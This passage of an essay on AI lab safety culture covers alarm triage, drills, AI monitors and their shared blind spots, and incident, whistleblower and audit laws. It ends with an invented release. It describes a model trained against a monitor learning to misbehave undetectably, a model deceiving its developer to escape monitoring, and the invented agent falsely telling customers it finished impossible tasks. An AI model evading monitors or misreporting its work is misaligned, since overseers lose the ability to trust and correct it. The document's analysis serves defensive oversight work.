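A lab has to distinguish an alarm that will never matter from one that has not mattered yet. If a type of alarm has gone off 3,000 times without a real case, then by the 3/*n* rule fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are likely to be real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend at least 83 hours, on average, to find one. That is far too long to spend catching a rude reply, but well worth it to catch someone copying the model's weights. When the threat is that serious, the lab should keep the alarm and refine what triggers it, or have software block the action automatically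 so that nobody has to read 1,000 alarms to catch it.

### When few people remember the last accident

A fast-growing company can forget an accident much sooner than NASA did. If a lab doubles its staff every year, at most a quarter of its employees two years after an incident will have been there when it happened.

Drills give newcomers some of the missing experience. Software companies already run them on live systems. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down the company's servers at random, so engineers have to build services that keep working when a server fails. An AI lab could practise cutting off a group of agents that has started attacking other computers, or responding to a report that someone has copied its weights. It could also practise going back to an older model and see whether it can do so in two hours, rather than the day or so it took OpenAI.

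Drills are good at finding latent conditions, such as an emergency password that only a former employee knows. There is much less evidence that they keep people wary. Drills stop being useful when staff know the date and prepare for it, so a lab should run some without warning, at night or on a Sunday. A lab that passes ten drills in a row should make the next one harder.

Regular questions from managers take less effort. A lab's managers could ask about hazards every week, as supervisors at Western Mining did every day. If the finding about certainty also holds for real events, "What nearly went wrong this week?" should get better answers than "Did anything go wrong?", because its wording implies that something nearly did. Staff will stop answering if nobody acts on their answers, so a manager should start each meeting by reporting what was done about last week's.

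### Letting AI models do the watching

Lab staff can't read a million sessions a day, but an AI model can, and it will check the last as thoroughly as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated detector also stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Labs should use AI models for this constant monitoring.

However, a watcher may share blind spots with the model it watches, or with another watcher. Suppose one AI monitor catches 90 of 100 dangerous actions, and a lab can add one of two others:

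| Second monitor | Catches alone | Catches of the 10 that the first missed | Missed by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to the first | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Weaker, but built differently | 80 | 6 | 4 |

The weaker monitor is the better choice because it halves the number of misses. A lab that compared the two monitors' separate scores would pick the wrong one, so it should instead test new monitors on cases the current one missed. This is also a reason to use another company's model as one of the monitors, although the lab would have to trust that company with its data. Even that may not be enough, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

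Training can make things worse. If a lab penalises a model whenever the monitor flags its behaviour, the model may learn to behave better or to misbehave in ways the monitor can't detect. The alarms stop in both cases, so the lab can find out which happened only if it has another monitor that wasn't used in the training.

AI monitors also can't raise an alarm about an agent whose logs they never receive, so people still have to ask what the monitors aren't covering. For example, outside reviewers from METR found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. People could read some unflagged sessions at random, but this finds only common problems. If reviewers read 200 a day for a month and find no sign of a problem, they can say only that it probably affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 sessions. For rarer dangers, they would do better to attack the monitoring themselves and see which attacks it misses.

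### What outsiders can require

A lab under pressure can drop any of these practices, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Laws and outside auditors can make them harder to drop.

The EU code comes closest to asking for intelligent wariness. Developers who sign it promise to promote "a healthy risk culture" and to make sure the people responsible for serious risks take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The code gives seven examples of a healthy culture. Some are easy to produce on demand, such as leaders explaining the company's safety framework to staff, or an annual notice about the whistleblower policy. Others are much more informative, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use and managers act on, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Another measure covers resources, including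 computing power, which OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI had struggled to get.

The code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the underlying law in other ways. The European Commission could begin to enforce that law on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission will need skilled inspectors, because judging a company's culture is harder than checking whether it has published a document. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the EU to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

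American states have concentrated on incidents, transparency and, in Illinois, audits.

| | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Staff who speak up | Outside audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No retaliation, as one sign of a healthy culture | External assurance "as appropriate" |
| California | 15 days | Protection for staff who manage the risk of critical incidents | Not required |
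| New York | 72 hours | No protection in this law | Not required |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Protection similar to California's | Every year from 2028 |

All three states also require developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

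Most near misses therefore fall outside the law, although Reason considered them the best source of data when accidents are rare. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the 2026 hack involving OpenAI, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI itself had asked the state to expand the law's safeguards. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

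New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under it. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred. This gives companies less time to argue about whether they are sure, but the act copies California's narrow definition of an incident, so they will report the same few events sooner. Including near misses in the definition would probably do more to keep companies wary than shortening the deadline.

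A less prominent rule in California's law may help more. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, update them monthly on the response, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. This is close to Reason's advice about confidentiality and feedback. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the protections leave out contractors, outside auditors and employees whose work does not directly concern critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. Even for covered employees, the danger must be "specific and substantial", so the new law gives little help to someone who merely feels that a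 model is slightly off.

### When all the paperwork is in order

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law and explain any deviations. Under a draft of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*), neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't tie the auditor's pay to the results. But the company still chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

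The larger problem is that each company writes its own safety framework. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the rules on these frameworks. A lab that promises 50 demanding tests and completes 48 has two deviations to explain, but it would have none if it had only promised to "consider appropriate testing". Lawyers will notice this and advise their clients to promise less. The public and the state will also see only a redacted report, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full one.

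Companies may respond to these rules by producing documents, much as the anxious organizations Reason described wrote another procedure after each incident. Staff who spend their week proving they followed the process have less time to wonder what it misses. Fines probably won't change this. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies it applies to, which all earn over $500 million a year.

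A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* argues that the code's structure makes this kind of gaming harder. Every detailed commitment serves a broad one, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, so a company can't comply by perfecting a single measure that doesn't help meet the broad goal. This is sensible, but a broad goal is harder to enforce because a company can always argue that it met it.

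One part of the Illinois audit could reach beyond the documents. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has really empowered the senior people responsible for safety. The law doesn't define "internal controls", so a good auditor could ask for the last three launches that were delayed or changed because someone raised a concern, then interview the people who raised those concerns. A company with excellent records but no such launches would need to explain why it had none.

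### An invented release

In an invented case, a lab plans to release an update to an AI agent that does office work. The update has passed every test, and users in a trial prefer it to the old version. On the Friday before the launch, ten testers privately estimate the chance that the lab will have to withdraw it within a month. Eight write 5% or less, but the other two write 30% and 40%. One of those two says the agent finishes some jobs suspiciously fast, and the other just doesn't trust it. Neither can show that anything is wrong.

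The lab has kept such estimates for its last 40 releases, all of which had passed their tests too:

| | Later withdrawn | Not withdrawn | Share withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least two uneasy testers | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Fewer than two | 1 | 30 | 3% |

When two testers were uneasy about a release, it was usually fine. But the lab had to withdraw a third of such releases, about ten times the share among the others.

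Managers estimate that a week's delay would cost $2 million, that a bad release would cost the lab and its customers $20 million, and that a week of investigation would find half of all serious faults. The expected saving from waiting is 1/3 × 1/2 × $20 million, or about $3.3 million, which is more than the delay would cost, so the lab should wait. Without the two uneasy testers, the expected saving would be only about $0.3 million, and the lab should launch.

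Nine releases are too few to be confident about the 33%. The true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%, and waiting is worthwhile only if it is above 20%. But the managers decide to wait, because the lab can recover from a lost week more easily than from a disaster.

One of the testers has already used the right to hold the launch for three days, and the managers extend the hold to a week. The two testers and a few engineers do a premortem. Several write similar stories in which the agent told customers it had done work that it hadn't. Nobody had tested for this, because every task in the test set could be completed. They give both versions of the agent 200 impossible tasks, such as sending a file that doesn't exist. The old version reports failure 190 times and the new one only 120 times.

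The lab now has a fault it can fix and a new test for every later release. Nobody was hurt, so the lab has nothing to report under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

The week could also have turned up nothing. The lab should then thank the two testers, launch to a small fraction of users first, and update its table. If the release did well, the share of releases withdrawn after two testers were uneasy would fall from 3 in 9 to 3 in 10, and the lab would give slightly less weight to the next case of two uneasy testers.
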